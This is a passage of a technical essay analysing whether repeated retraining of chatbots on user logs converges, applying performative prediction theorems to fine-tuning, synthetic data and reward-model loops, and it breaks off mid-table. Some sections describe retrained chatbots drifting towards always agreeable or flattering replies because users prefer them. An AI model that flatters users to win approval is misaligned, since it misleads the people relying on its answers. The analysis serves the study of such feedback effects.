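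The way a chatbot turns probabilities into text can add another jump. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9% as the first word of an answer, and a tiny change in the weights reverses these figures. A chatbot that always picks the most probable word now gives the opposite answer every time, and the rest of the reply changes with it. If the chatbot instead draws each word at random according to its probability, only about one answer in 500 changes. Random sampling therefore makes the data respond more smoothly to changes in the model.

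Mofakhami and colleagues argue that none of the major applications of performative prediction justifies measuring sensitivity in terms of a model's parameters. They measure it in terms of predictions, and note that people often react to something downstream of a prediction, such as a decision based on it. For a chatbot, this would be the text the user reads.

A developer could measure this response by running two versions side by side, as Meta did for a week at a time, and comparing the difference between their replies with the difference between their logs. This requires a way to measure the distance between conversations, and there is no obvious choice. Doubling every distance would not matter, because ε would double and β would halve. But a measure based on topic and one based on tone could disagree about which of two changes is larger. The problem with parameter distance mainly affects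 the proof, because nobody needs the parameters themselves to converge. Whether the replies converge depends on how sensitive the logs are to changes in the replies, and the original theorem does not use that sensitivity.

### Fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint

The theorem assumes that each new model is the exact best fit to the latest data. In practice, developers often take a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier model's parameters, and train it for a limited time on new data. This is closer to repeated gradient descent, for which Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence under a stricter condition.

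Short training also corrects errors on rare requests more slowly than exact refitting does. Hardt shows for squared loss that the frequency of different inputs does not affect an exact refit if the model can represent the correct answer for each of them. A single gradient step does depend on frequency, because common inputs contribute more to the average gradient. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1% of the log and does not overlap with the rest. With a step size of 1, each step removes 1% of the model's remaining error on that kind of request, so halving the error takes 69 steps. Exact refitting removes all of it in one round. Short fine-tuning can therefore preserve old behaviour on rare requests through several releases, even if the log contains evidence against it.

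When the loss is not convex, the trained model depends on the starting checkpoint as well as the log, so two developers with the same log but different checkpoints may end up with models that behave differently. If a developer always fine-tunes from one fixed base model, each release depends on the latest log and the base, which is fairly close to the theorem's retraining map. If the developer fine-tunes from the last release instead, each release also depends on the whole sequence of earlier logs.

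A model can also stop changing without being stable. At u = v = 0, the gradient of the small network's loss is zero, so gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. Yet the output is 0 instead of 1, and a full refit would find a much better model. A small change to the parameters would be enough for gradient descent to escape this point, but other models may be better than any with similar parameters and still be far from the best overall. A developer who sees no change after fine-tuning therefore has weaker evidence of performative stability than one who sees no change after retraining from scratch.

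Fine-tuning can make the loop more stable than exact refitting would, because smaller updates overshoot less, which can reduce oscillations. However, the theorem's exact convergence rate no longer applies, and the final model may depend on where training began.

### Why the same release can produce different data

The theorem assumes that the distribution map has no memory. If a developer released a chatbot in January, replaced it in March and brought it back in June, June's log would have to match January's, apart from sampling error. But by June, users may have learned how to phrase their requests, and they may remember things that the March version did better. Some will have switched to a rival, and those who remain will be asking about different news.

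The user studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Hicke and Tomlinson suggest that individual habits settle quickly, but new users keep arriving, and users who switch models may start experimenting again.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data. In one of their examples, the outcome after each release is

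$$y_t = 1 + \varepsilon y_{t-1} + \varepsilon\theta_t,$$

and the developer uses squared loss, so each new model equals the last outcome. With ε = 0.6 and a first model of 1 fitted to an outcome of 1, the sequence is 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on without limit. A developer who compared two models while holding the previous outcome fixed would find that the data move by 0.6 per unit of change in the model. Since γ and β are equal here, this would seem to satisfy the original condition comfortably. But each release also inherits 0.6 of the last outcome, which the previous model had shaped. Together these effects multiply the distance between successive models by 1.2. In this example, retraining converges only if ε is below ½.

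A week-long trial like Meta's may show people's first reaction but not the accumulated effect. If the developer in the example left one model in place, the data would eventually move by 1.5 for each unit of change in the model, two and a half times the initial response. Brown and colleagues also note that the data can alternate between two distributions when the dependence on the past is strong enough, even if the developer never changes the model.

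Competition can similarly keep retraining from converging. Suppose two developers each train a chatbot on its users' expectations, which move by 0.6 for each unit of change in that chatbot and by another 0.6 for each unit of change in the rival's. Either developer's retraining would converge if the other stopped releasing new versions. If they start from the same model and both retrain, each round multiplies their distance from the stable point by 1.2. Neither developer could discover this by studying only how users respond to its own releases.

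Outside events are less threatening. Lee and Zrnic treat a share w of the data as coming from a source that the model does not affect but which may change over time:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-w)\,D(\theta) + w\,P_t.$$

P_t is the distribution from the outside source in round t. Each round now has a different stable model. If the other assumptions hold, each refit multiplies the distance to the current round's stable model by at most (1 − w)ρ. If ρ is 1.5 and 40% of the data come from outside, this factor is 0.9, so retraining moves toward the current stable model, which it might not do without the outside data.

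Between releases, however, the stable model changes. Suppose each refit halves the deployed model's distance from the stable value, which then rises by 0.2. The deployed model ends up 0.4 behind and stays there for as long as the drift continues. If each refit left 90% of the distance instead of half, it would end up 2 behind. Hardt shows that the models settle into a repeating cycle if the events follow a regular pattern, such as school terms, and the feedback is weak enough. Events therefore move the point that the models approach, whereas memory and competition can prevent convergence altogether.

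### People who leave or complain at a threshold

The theorem requires the data to change gradually with the model. Farina and Perdomo call the requirement that the model's influence be weak and vary smoothly "patently false in practice", because institutions often base decisions on a cut-off.

Chatbot users also make abrupt decisions, such as cancelling a subscription or pressing thumbs down, but the theorem concerns the distribution of data across all users, whose thresholds may differ. Suppose the quality of replies falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on some scale. If every user's threshold for leaving is 0.5, they all leave at once. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, a tenth of users leave, and if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 2% do. The response is smooth in the last two cases, but five times as strong when the thresholds are closer together. A smooth response can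 therefore still make ε too large if many users are near their thresholds.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) supports this distinction in a neighbouring field, the study of people who adapt to a yes-or-no decision rule. It proves that the standard model, which assumes rational individuals, necessarily produces jumps in the aggregate data, and argues that real data often lacks such jumps. It proposes a model in which people respond with some noise. The choice of model also affects which decision rules are stable, since the standard model leads to extreme rules that impose the greatest burden on the people they judge.

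Jumps are still possible when many users move together. An employer might switch thousands of staff to another chatbot on the same day, or a widely reported failure might push many people past their thresholds in the same week. A developer's cut-offs are probably less of a problem. Meta keeps a reply for training only if its score is above a threshold, but scores vary from reply to reply, so a small change in the model mainly affects replies near the threshold.

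A jump can eliminate every stable model, as in the earlier example of a forecast that flips the outcome at ½. But it matters only if the sequence of models reaches it. We would have to measure whether a chatbot's users respond smoothly enough near its current behaviour, because abrupt decisions by individual users don't settle the question.

### Enough data from the right people

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples requires more conversations than any developer could collect. If a developer represents each conversation as a list of 1,000 numbers and εδ is again 0.1, the formula requires about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations per round.

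This requirement comes from the proof, which relies on the sample resembling the entire data distribution. Farina and Perdomo need only an accurate estimate of the average gradient. If no data point has an enormous gradient, averaging reduces the error at the same rate in any number of dimensions. For convex losses, the number of samples per release that their method needs to find a stable mixture grows as 1/τ², where τ is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.01, this is 10,000 samples, before constants and logarithms.

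The number of releases is harder to reduce. Their method needs a number roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case at high accuracy. They note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. The exponential need for data is no reason to expect instability, but a language model with billions of parameters could never be released often enough for even the improved guarantee to apply.

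Collecting more ratings also cannot correct for who gives them. The theorem assumes that the sample comes from D(θ), but most replies receive no rating. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied, and that 5% of satisfied users leave a rating compared with 20% of dissatisfied ones. Then 4% of all users leave a good rating and 4% leave a bad one, so satisfaction in the log is 50% however many ratings the developer collects. If a better version raises true satisfaction to 90%, logged satisfaction rises to 69%. That is a 19-point increase in the log for a 10-point increase among users, so selective rating can strengthen the model's influence on the data used to retrain it.

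Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study retraining when the developer sees only some outcomes. They show that using only those cases can mislead retraining and undermine the convergence guarantee. They propose training against the worst case within a range that is assumed to be known for the probability of a positive outcome. They do not discuss chatbot ratings, but the problem there is closely similar because only some users leave ratings. One could restore the theorem's assumption by defining D(θ) as the data from those users. Retraining might then converge, but to a model fitted to them rather than to all users.

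### Training against a reward model

The theorem assumes that each round of retraining compares every candidate model on the same data, which the last deployed model produced, and picks the one with the lowest average loss. Training a model to imitate the kept replies fits this assumption reasonably well, because the distribution map can include whatever filtering selected those replies.

Reinforcement learning does not fit the theorem's assumption that retraining minimises a loss on logged data. Fitting the reward model does minimise such a loss, but the chatbot's objective is then computed on replies the chatbot generates during training, and the logged ratings affect that objective only through the reward model. A proof that the fitted reward model changes little when the log changes little would therefore cover only the first of these two steps.

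The other half may lack the curvature that the theorem relies on. If training only maximizes the expected score, the best chatbot always gives the top-scoring reply. A slight change in the ratings can make a different reply score highest, and the best chatbot then always gives that reply instead. Perdomo and colleagues' example with a linear loss alternates between extremes for the same reason. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which makes the switch gradual.

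Perdomo and colleagues describe repeated retraining as a form of reinforcement learning in which a developer collects a batch of data under one policy, the rule that selects actions, and then finds the best policy for that batch. Later work developed this into performative reinforcement learning. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the deployed policy in this setting changes both the reward and how the environment moves from one state to the next. For a chatbot, these would be how users rate a reply and what they write after it. Earlier work on performative reinforcement learning used repeated retraining to find stable policies, so the field is a more natural starting point than the original theorem. But its reward comes from the environment, whereas a chatbot's reward model is an estimate from past judgements and can be wrong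 about the replies that training later favours.

### Status of each assumption

The consequences in this table concern the original theorem only.

| Assumption | Status for a retrained chatbot | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is strongly convex in the parameters | Fails; an ordinary weight penalty does not repair it | Parameters need not settle, but replies still may |
| The data move little per unit of parameter distance | Fails as a useful measure; the response to replies needs measuring | The proof no longer applies; convergence of replies remains open |
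| Each release is an exact refit | Fails when developers fine-tune briefly from a checkpoint | The rate changes, and the final model can depend on the checkpoint |
| The same model always produces the same data | Fails | Memory and rivals can prevent convergence; outside events make the stable model move |
| The data respond smoothly | Fails for individuals; plausible but unmeasured for a large population | A shared threshold can remove every stable model |
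| The sample is large enough and represents D(θ) | The original sample size is unattainable; ratings are selective | The exponential size is specific to the proof; selective ratings can change the loop itself |
| Training minimises a loss on the logged data | Roughly holds for imitation; fails for reinforcement learning with a reward model | The theorem does not cover the reward-model loop, which needs its own analysis |

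## Newer theorems that need weaker conditions

Several assumptions that chatbots do not meet come from how Perdomo and colleagues proved their theorem, and later proofs avoid them. Mofakhami and colleagues measure the distance between two models by their predictions instead of their parameters. Hardt allows feedback of any strength, provided that part of the training target does not depend on the model. Farina and Perdomo assume nothing about how users respond. Each result has its own conditions, and they do not all prove that the same thing converges.

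### Convergence of predictions

The earlier two-parameter network shows why predictions are easier to work with than parameters. Its loss, ½(uv − 1)², is not convex in u and v, but in terms of the output w = uv it is ½(w − 1)², which is convex and has a single minimum. All the best parameter settings give the same w.

Mofakhami and colleagues apply this idea to retraining. In their framework the data depend on the deployed model's predictions, f, and the loss has to be strongly convex only in those predictions. The distance between two models, ‖f − f′‖, is the square root of the average squared difference between their predictions on the data that existed before any deployment. To measure how far the data move, they use the Pearson chi-squared divergence,

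$$\chi^2(D', D) = \sum_z \frac{(p'(z)-p(z))^2}{p(z)},$$

where p(z) and p′(z) are the frequencies of a data point z under D and D′. If one kind of conversation grows from 1% of the log to 2%, the divergence is about 0.01. If it grows from nothing to 1%, the divergence is infinite. The framework therefore requires shared support: any data that one model can produce must also be possible under every other model. The sensitivity ε is now the smallest number for which χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖² always holds.

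The theorem uses two more constants. M is the largest gradient that the loss can have with respect to a prediction. C limits how much a deployment can hide differences between models by making some inputs rarer. If two models differ only on requests that a deployment makes 50 times rarer, C is at least 50. Retraining converges to a unique set of predictions if

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1,$$

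and each round multiplies the distance from those predictions by at most this ratio.

The proof resembles the original one. After a refit to the data of f′, no small change to the predictions lowers the average loss. Replacing those data with the data of f changes the average gradient by at most an amount proportional to M and to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The curvature γ then limits how far the best predictions can move. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the earth mover's distance would not work here by constructing an example in which sensitivity by that measure is arbitrarily small, yet retraining alternates between two models forever.

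The theorem also requires a convex class of prediction functions, which means that the average of two permitted models' predictions must also be the output of a permitted model. Networks of a fixed size generally don't satisfy this. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers only squared error. If 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, the predictions are guaranteed to come close to the stable ones but may not reach them. The remaining gap depends on how well the networks can approximate the best possible predictions.

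They tested this theorem on the credit data from the earlier lending simulation, using a two-layer network with six hidden units. The lender rejects each applicant with probability q plus the network's prediction, which lies between 0 and 1 − q. Rejected applicants replace their easily changed features with those of another applicant chosen at random. For a network, the theorem guarantees convergence to a small neighbourhood if q is above about 0.67. Retraining settled when q was 0.7 or 0.9, consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover the other two values they tried, 0.1 and 0.4. But at q = 0.9 the lender rejects between 90% and 100% of applicants whatever the network predicts, so the network has little influence on the data. The experiment usefully shows that a non-convex model can converge under weak feedback, but it provides little evidence about strong feedback.

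Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, removed C from the condition by measuring the distance between predictions on the deployed model's own data. The condition becomes √ε·M/γ < 1, and they prove that the resulting convergence rate is the best possible without further assumptions. They also report that training on an equal mixture of the last two models' data raises the limit from 1 to about 1.155 when C is close to 1. Averaging seems to help mainly with oscillation. For example, in the linear recursion θ′ = 1 + bθ, replacing θ with the average of the last two models makes the recursion converge for b = −1.2, but it still diverges for b = 1.2.

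### Testing next-word prediction against these conditions

Developers usually train language models with cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. This loss is convex in the probabilities but not strongly convex, because moving probability from one wrong word to another leaves it unchanged. The gradient is also a problem because its size, 1/p, has no upper limit as p approaches zero. Setting a minimum probability would limit the gradient, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that minimum could be at most 1/100,000, so the gradient bound M would be at least 100,000.

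Cross-entropy behaves better as a function of the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Its gradient with respect to the logits has norm at most √2. The loss is flat in one direction, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but fixing the average logit at zero removes this direction. If the logits are also bounded, the loss is strongly convex in them.

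However, the curvature is tiny. When one word's logit rises and another's falls by the same amount, the curvature is at most the average of their two probabilities. For the two least likely of 100,000 words, this average cannot exceed 0.00001. Since M is at least about 1, the theorem would require Cε to be below one ten-billionth. Cross-entropy can therefore meet the conditions on the loss, but only with curvature so small that the limit on users' responses is useless. This is a worst-case calculation, so a real loop could still converge.

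The requirements on the data are just as hard to meet. A chatbot that draws each word from its full set of probabilities gives every possible reply some chance, so two versions have the same support. If the chatbot always picks the most probable word, or ignores all words below a cut-off, each version may produce replies that the other never would, which makes the chi-squared divergence between them infinite.

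Even with full sampling, the chi-squared divergence between two models' replies grows very quickly with length. Suppose the models' probabilities for each word differ by a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, whatever words came before. For a reply of n words, the divergence is 1.1ⁿ − 1, which is about 13,800 for 100 words. The average difference between their next-word predictions need not grow with length, so ε has to be enormous. Measuring the distance between predictions instead of parameters solves the problem of redundant parameters, but the theorem still doesn't give a usable guarantee for a chatbot.

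### Strong feedback with a stable signal

Hardt assumes less about the size of the feedback and more about its form. The average outcome for an input x is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = s(x) + b f(x),$$

where s(x) is the stable signal and f(x) is the deployed model's prediction. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The signal might be the video's quality, and b is positive because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently.

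The developer refits with squared loss plus a penalty, δf(x)², on large predictions. If the average outcome for an input is ȳ, the best prediction a minimises (a − ȳ)² + δa². Setting the slope to zero gives a = ȳ/(1+δ), so

$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + b f_t(x)}{1+\delta}.$$

The release multiplier is b/(1+δ), and retraining converges exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. A developer who can choose δ can therefore make retraining converge for any b by setting δ large enough. In the earlier example with b = 1.2, the penalty of ¼θ² corresponds to δ = 0.5 and gives a multiplier of 0.8.

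Retraining with that penalty led to 3.33 instead of the original stable value of −5, which looked like a disadvantage. Hardt answers that the penalised predictions are still proportional to the signal. If one video has quality 1 and another has quality 2, then with b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5 the model settles at predictions of 3.33 and 6.67. Both are much too low for the watch times they produce, but they rank the better video first. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are −5 and −10, which rank the worse video first. A platform that only needs a ranking should therefore prefer the penalised model.

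This argument depends on feedback being equally strong for every input. Hardt also analyses coefficients that vary with x, and then the model settles at s(x)/(1 + δ − b(x)). Suppose people watch the better video for the same time however prominently the platform shows it, so its coefficient is 0, while the worse one's is still 1.2. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 1.33 for the better video and 3.33 for the worse one. Retraining converges, but the ranking now reflects feedback more than quality. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a style of reply that becomes popular mostly because users keep seeing it.

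If only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the signal for any feedback strength b ≥ 0, as long as the first model is not exactly opposed to the signal. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal by at most b/(α+b), where α is the size of the signal. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, this factor is 0.9, and a model that starts at a right angle to the signal is within 14 degrees of it after 20 rounds.

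Rescaling a ranking system's scores is harmless, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. Doubling a chatbot's logits, however, changes its behaviour. If it gave two replies probabilities of 60% and 40%, it would now give them 69% and 31%. A developer could still fix the size of the logits, but this would also fix how varied the chatbot's replies are.

### The softmax version

Language models don't use squared loss, but Hardt derives a similar recursion for cross-entropy. Suppose the probabilities in the next training set are the softmax of s(x) + bf(x), where f(x) now stands for the deployed model's logits. An exact refit reproduces those probabilities, so the new logits are s(x) + bf(x). Hardt's version also lets one word's logit affect another's.

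Suppose a chatbot opens a reply with a greeting with probability p, and let f be the log-odds of a greeting, log(p/(1−p)). If the stable signal is 0.4 and there is no feedback (b = 0), the chatbot greets 60% of users. With b = 0.5, the log-odds settle at 0.8 and it greets 69%. With b = 1.2, the log-odds grow without limit. Starting from even odds, the chatbot then greets 95% of users after five rounds and more than 99.99% after ten.

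Hardt's cross-entropy result does not include a penalty, and the formula with 1 + δ applies only to squared loss. The result therefore covers language models with weak feedback and those that diverge under strong feedback, but it does not show how to stabilise the latter. A penalty on large logits would probably keep a model from becoming ever more certain, but the simple rule for where the model settles would no longer apply. Chatbot developers more often penalise movement away from an earlier model, which has a different effect.

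It is also unclear whether the log-odds of real users' requests and choices respond linearly. Hardt notes that other response curves also work if the loss matches them, but a developer who trains with cross-entropy has already chosen the loss.

### Estimating the feedback from three models

In Hardt's recursion, a developer can calculate b from three successive models. Each change in the predictions equals the previous change times the release multiplier, b/(1+δ), so dividing the second change by the first and multiplying by 1 + δ gives b.

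Suppose that s = 1, b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, and that the first model is 0. The next two models are 0.667 and 1.2, so the changes are 0.667 and 0.533. Their ratio is 0.8, and multiplying it by 1.5 recovers b = 1.2. The signal s is 1.5 × (0.667 − 0.8 × 0) = 1, and the stable value without the penalty is 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5. With many inputs, the developer estimates the ratio by multiplying the two changes at each input, averaging the products, and dividing by the average square of the earlier change. Since none of this requires convergence, Hardt suggests that a developer could stop after two refits and jump to the stable model.

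The method is attractive for chatbots because it needs only a few releases, but it assumes that nothing else changes between them. If the signal in the example rises from 1 to 1.1 before the second refit, the third model is 1.267 instead of 1.2, which changes the ratio to 0.9 and the estimate of b to 1.35. Hardt shows that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio doesn't identify b without further assumptions. New users, news events and rival chatbots could cause such changes between monthly releases.

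Jumping to the stable model can also magnify small errors. With a signal of 1, the stable value is 10 if b is 0.9 and 20 if b is 0.95. The estimate of b also becomes less reliable as the models converge, because the changes between them shrink while the sampling noise does not. Three releases could give a developer a rough idea of the sign and strength of the feedback, which is more than the original theorem's ρ provides, but they would not justify skipping the releases in between.

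### Mixtures of human and model-written text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on their own output. For a given context, let P* be the probabilities of the next word in a fixed source of real data, and let Pₜ be the current model's probabilities. Each new training set contains a share λ of text from the current model and a share 1 − λ of real data. An exact fit with cross-entropy reproduces the probabilities in the mixture, so

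$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*).$$

After t rounds, a fraction λᵗ of the initial error remains. If 90% of every training set is synthetic (λ = 0.9), only 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds. With no real data, λ is 1 and the model does not change, though in practice finite samples would make it drift.

The share of real data may vary or even shrink from round to round, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If the share is a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, the shares add up to only 1, and about 29% of the initial error remains forever.

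Developers may keep their old training data instead of replacing it. Suppose that each round adds r units of real data and g units from the current model to a growing pool. The model already matches the existing pool, and its own new text matches too, so only the new real data change anything. They make up a smaller part of the pool every time. Hardt shows that the error then shrinks roughly as

$$t^{-r/(r+g)}.$$

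When 10% of each addition is real, the exponent is −0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many rounds. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the initial pool is the same size as one round's addition.

| Rounds | Error left when each round replaces the data | Error left when the pool keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
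| 1,000 | Practically none | 52% |

Keeping old data makes successive models change less, which a developer could mistake for convergence to the real distribution. After 100 rounds, the model barely changes between releases, although two-thirds of the original error remains. Dropping or down-weighting old synthetic data would avoid this.

The real data also have to cover the right contexts. Hardt's formula applies to each context separately, so having 10% real data overall doesn't help with a kind of request that appears only in synthetic data. If a developer mixes chat logs with encyclopedia articles, the articles may keep the chatbot's general knowledge close to human text but have little effect on how it responds to someone who is upset.

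### What in a user log is independent of the model

In these formulas, "real data" means data that don't change when the model does. Text written by people may not qualify, because the previous model can influence what people write. Users' requests are partly independent of the model, since individual habits seem to change slowly, but some requests are replies to the chatbot's last message, and its earlier performance affects what people ask for.

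An annotator's correction of a reply is less independent of the model than a reply the same annotator writes from scratch. Correcting one wrong date leaves the rest of the model's wording in the training set. Similarly, a user's rating may partly reflect whether the reply solved their problem and partly what they have come to expect from the chatbot.

The best candidates for a stable signal are outcomes determined by something outside the conversation. If a user asks for a program, a given program passes or fails a fixed set of tests regardless of which chatbot wrote it. The test result is therefore a stable signal for that request, although the chatbot may still influence which programs users ask for. Advice, jokes and companionship have no equivalent test, so a developer has to rely more on judgements that earlier models may have shaped.

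A stable signal can still be a bad one. If users have always preferred flattering answers, that preference is independent of the model, and retraining will move towards it. The same applies to text from an old chatbot that is no longer updated. If every training set is 10% replies from a fixed 2024 model and 90% replies from the current one, the formula gives convergence to the 2024 model, including its mistakes. Hardt's result makes stability plausible even when a model strongly influences its data, but the developer still has to find out what the signal is.

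### Stable mixtures of past models

Farina and Perdomo drop every assumption about how users respond, including the separation into signal and feedback. In exchange, they prove stability for a random mixture of models instead of for one model. Their result relies on the idea of regret from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks a model, sees new data and updates. After T rounds, regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, both measured on the data that actually arrived:

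$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta).$$

A method has no regret if Regret_T/T approaches zero whatever the data are. This must hold even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the learner's model, which is a much harsher case than users reacting to a chatbot.

Suppose a mixture picks one of the T past models uniformly at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that, in expectation, no single model's average loss on the mixture's data is lower than the mixture's by more than Regret_T/T. This holds because the mixture's disadvantage relative to any alternative θ′ is the average over all rounds of the expected difference in loss, ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′), on data produced by θₜ.

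The learner sees only one data point from each round, but it chooses θₜ before that point arrives, so the observed difference equals the expected difference on average. Replacing the expected differences with the observed ones therefore leaves the expectation unchanged. The average observed difference is at most Regret_T/T by definition. This calculation does not depend on the distribution map, because a no-regret guarantee holds for any data.

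The earlier example, in which a forecast flips its own outcome at ½ and no single forecast is stable, shows how this works. Suppose each forecast is the average of all outcomes so far instead of only the latest outcome. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on. Over the first eight rounds, a constant forecast of ½ would have had an average loss 0.235 lower than theirs. Over 1,000 rounds the difference is only 0.003, so the mixture of all 1,000 forecasts is almost stable.

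### Why the latest release may still be unstable

In the same example, the forecasts approach ½, but ½ is not stable. The mixture of forecasts is stable because some are slightly below ½ and produce ones, while others are exactly ½ and produce zeros. A developer who kept only the latest model would lose this balance.

To use the theorem directly, a chatbot developer would have to keep all past releases running and pick one at random for each conversation. That would be expensive, and users would sometimes get a very old model. If the developer doesn't do this, the theorem shows only that, on the logs so far, no fixed model would have done much better on average than the sequence of releases, which can be true even if the sequence never converges.

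The developer's method must also have no regret, and retraining on only the latest log does not meet this condition. In the example, it forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 when the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, so its loss is 1 in every round. A constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of ¼, so regret grows by ¾ per round. Farina and Perdomo's version of retraining fits each model to the entire history. For every update, Meta instead uses the most recent traffic to rebuild the set of replies its chatbot imitates.

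Under the theorem, a runaway can even count as stable if the parameters are bounded. In the recursion θ′ = 1 + 1.2θ with θ capped at 10, retraining pushes θ up to 10, where the outcome is 13 and the closest permitted prediction is still 10. The model is then stable because the developer has no better option, even though its predictions are wrong and θ has moved as far as it can. Farina and Perdomo present their result as explaining why common learning procedures do not produce runaway feedback loops. The result explains why a developer would eventually have no reason to choose a different mixture, but not why the chatbot would stay close to its original behaviour.

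Convexity returns when one asks which methods have no regret. The reduction itself does not require it, but the standard regret bounds do. For convex losses, gradient descent gives a mixture whose instability is at most

$$\frac{3GW}{2\sqrt{T}},$$

where G is the largest possible gradient and W is the width of the permitted range of parameters. After 36 monthly releases, this is a quarter of GW, which is itself an upper limit on how much two models' losses can differ on any data point. For strongly convex losses the bound falls faster, roughly as (log T)/T. Farina and Perdomo obtain a similar rate for ordinary squared loss and log loss, but that bound is also proportional to the number of parameters. For a model with billions of parameters and a few dozen releases, it guarantees nothing.

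A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so none of these bounds apply. A developer could get around this by keeping, say, ten fixed chatbots and updating only the probability of using each one. The average loss is linear in those probabilities and therefore convex. But the mixture would be stable only relative to other mixtures of the same ten chatbots, and the developer could still reduce the loss by training an eleventh.

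When a no-regret method exists, the result extends to situations that violate the original theorem's conditions. Farina and Perdomo let the data depend on the whole history of models, which covers users who remember earlier versions. The result then applies to the sequence of releases, because running a mixture of old models later would not recreate the same history. They also cover several developers whose models affect one another's data, as long as each developer uses a no-regret method. In both cases, they prove something weaker than convergence.

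Farina and Perdomo also show that a developer can get a single stable model from a mixture by averaging the parameters of its models. This works if the loss is strongly convex and smooth, ρ is at most 1, and the mixture is stable in a slightly stronger sense. Earlier finite-sample results did not cover the borderline case ρ = 1. Apart from that case, the conditions on the loss and ρ are the original theorem's, and a neural network fails them for the same reasons as before.

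## Loops that run through user choices and ratings

A model fitted to a log reproduces the frequencies in the log, but a model trained on users' choices makes the preferred replies more frequent. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a business plan with an agreeable reply 60% of the time and a critical one otherwise, and users who compare the two prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. A new model that imitates all the logged replies will also be agreeable 60% of the time, but one trained only to win approval will be agreeable every time, because users prefer the agreeable reply more often than not.

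Most of the convergence results so far concern models fitted to observed data. When each new model is trained towards the outputs users preferred, the loop can diverge even if users' tastes never change.

### From one release to the next in three steps

With a reward model, retraining has three steps. Users or annotators rate the deployed model's replies, the developer fits a reward model to the ratings, and the developer trains the next model against that reward model. Let s₁ be the most that the ratings can change per unit of change in the deployed model, s₂ the most that the reward model can change per unit of change in the ratings, and s₃ the most that the next model can change per unit of change in the reward model. If F(θ) is the model that retraining produces after θ, then

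$$\|F(\theta)-F(\theta')\| \le s_1 s_2 s_3\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If the product is below 1, Banach's theorem again implies that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The distance between two models here is the distance between their replies.

Because the sensitivities multiply, no single one determines whether the loop converges. If s₁ is 0.2, s₂ is 1.5 and s₃ is 2, the product is 0.6 and the loop converges. If the developer then trains twice as hard against the same reward model, s₃ becomes 4 and the product rises to 1.2, which no longer guarantees convergence, even though users react as before. When several behaviours are involved, the product is only an upper limit, since ratings may, for example, respond mainly to tone while the reward model is most sensitive to length. For a single behaviour, multiplying the three slopes with their signs gives the release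 multiplier m.

Developers usually limit the last step with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training then maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's. (From here on, τ is the strength of this penalty.) The best model gives a reply y the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

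where r(y) is the reward. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of a reply by 2.7 if τ is 1, and by about 22,000 if τ is 0.1.

### An illustration with two replies

The numbers in this example are invented to show what such a loop can do, and do not estimate how real users behave. Let p be the probability of the agreeable reply and x its log-odds, so p = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ). The reference model gives both replies equal chances. Users who have been seeing the agreeable reply with probability p prefer it with probability

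$$q = 0.5 + k(p-0.5).$$

If k is 1, users prefer each reply exactly as often as they have been seeing it. If k is −1, they tire of whichever is more common, and if k is 0, exposure has no effect. Let the difference in reward between the replies be q − 0.5. The next model's log-odds are then

$$x' = \frac{k(p-0.5)}{\tau}.$$

This has the same form as Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a real training method that uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses IPO because its best solution has an explicit formula. The only addition here is that q depends on exposure.

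At p = 0.5, p rises at a rate of ¼ per unit of x, so q rises at a rate of k/4. The reward changes by the same amount as q, and the penalty divides that change by τ, so the release multiplier is k/(4τ).

| k | τ | m at p = 0.5 | p in successive releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
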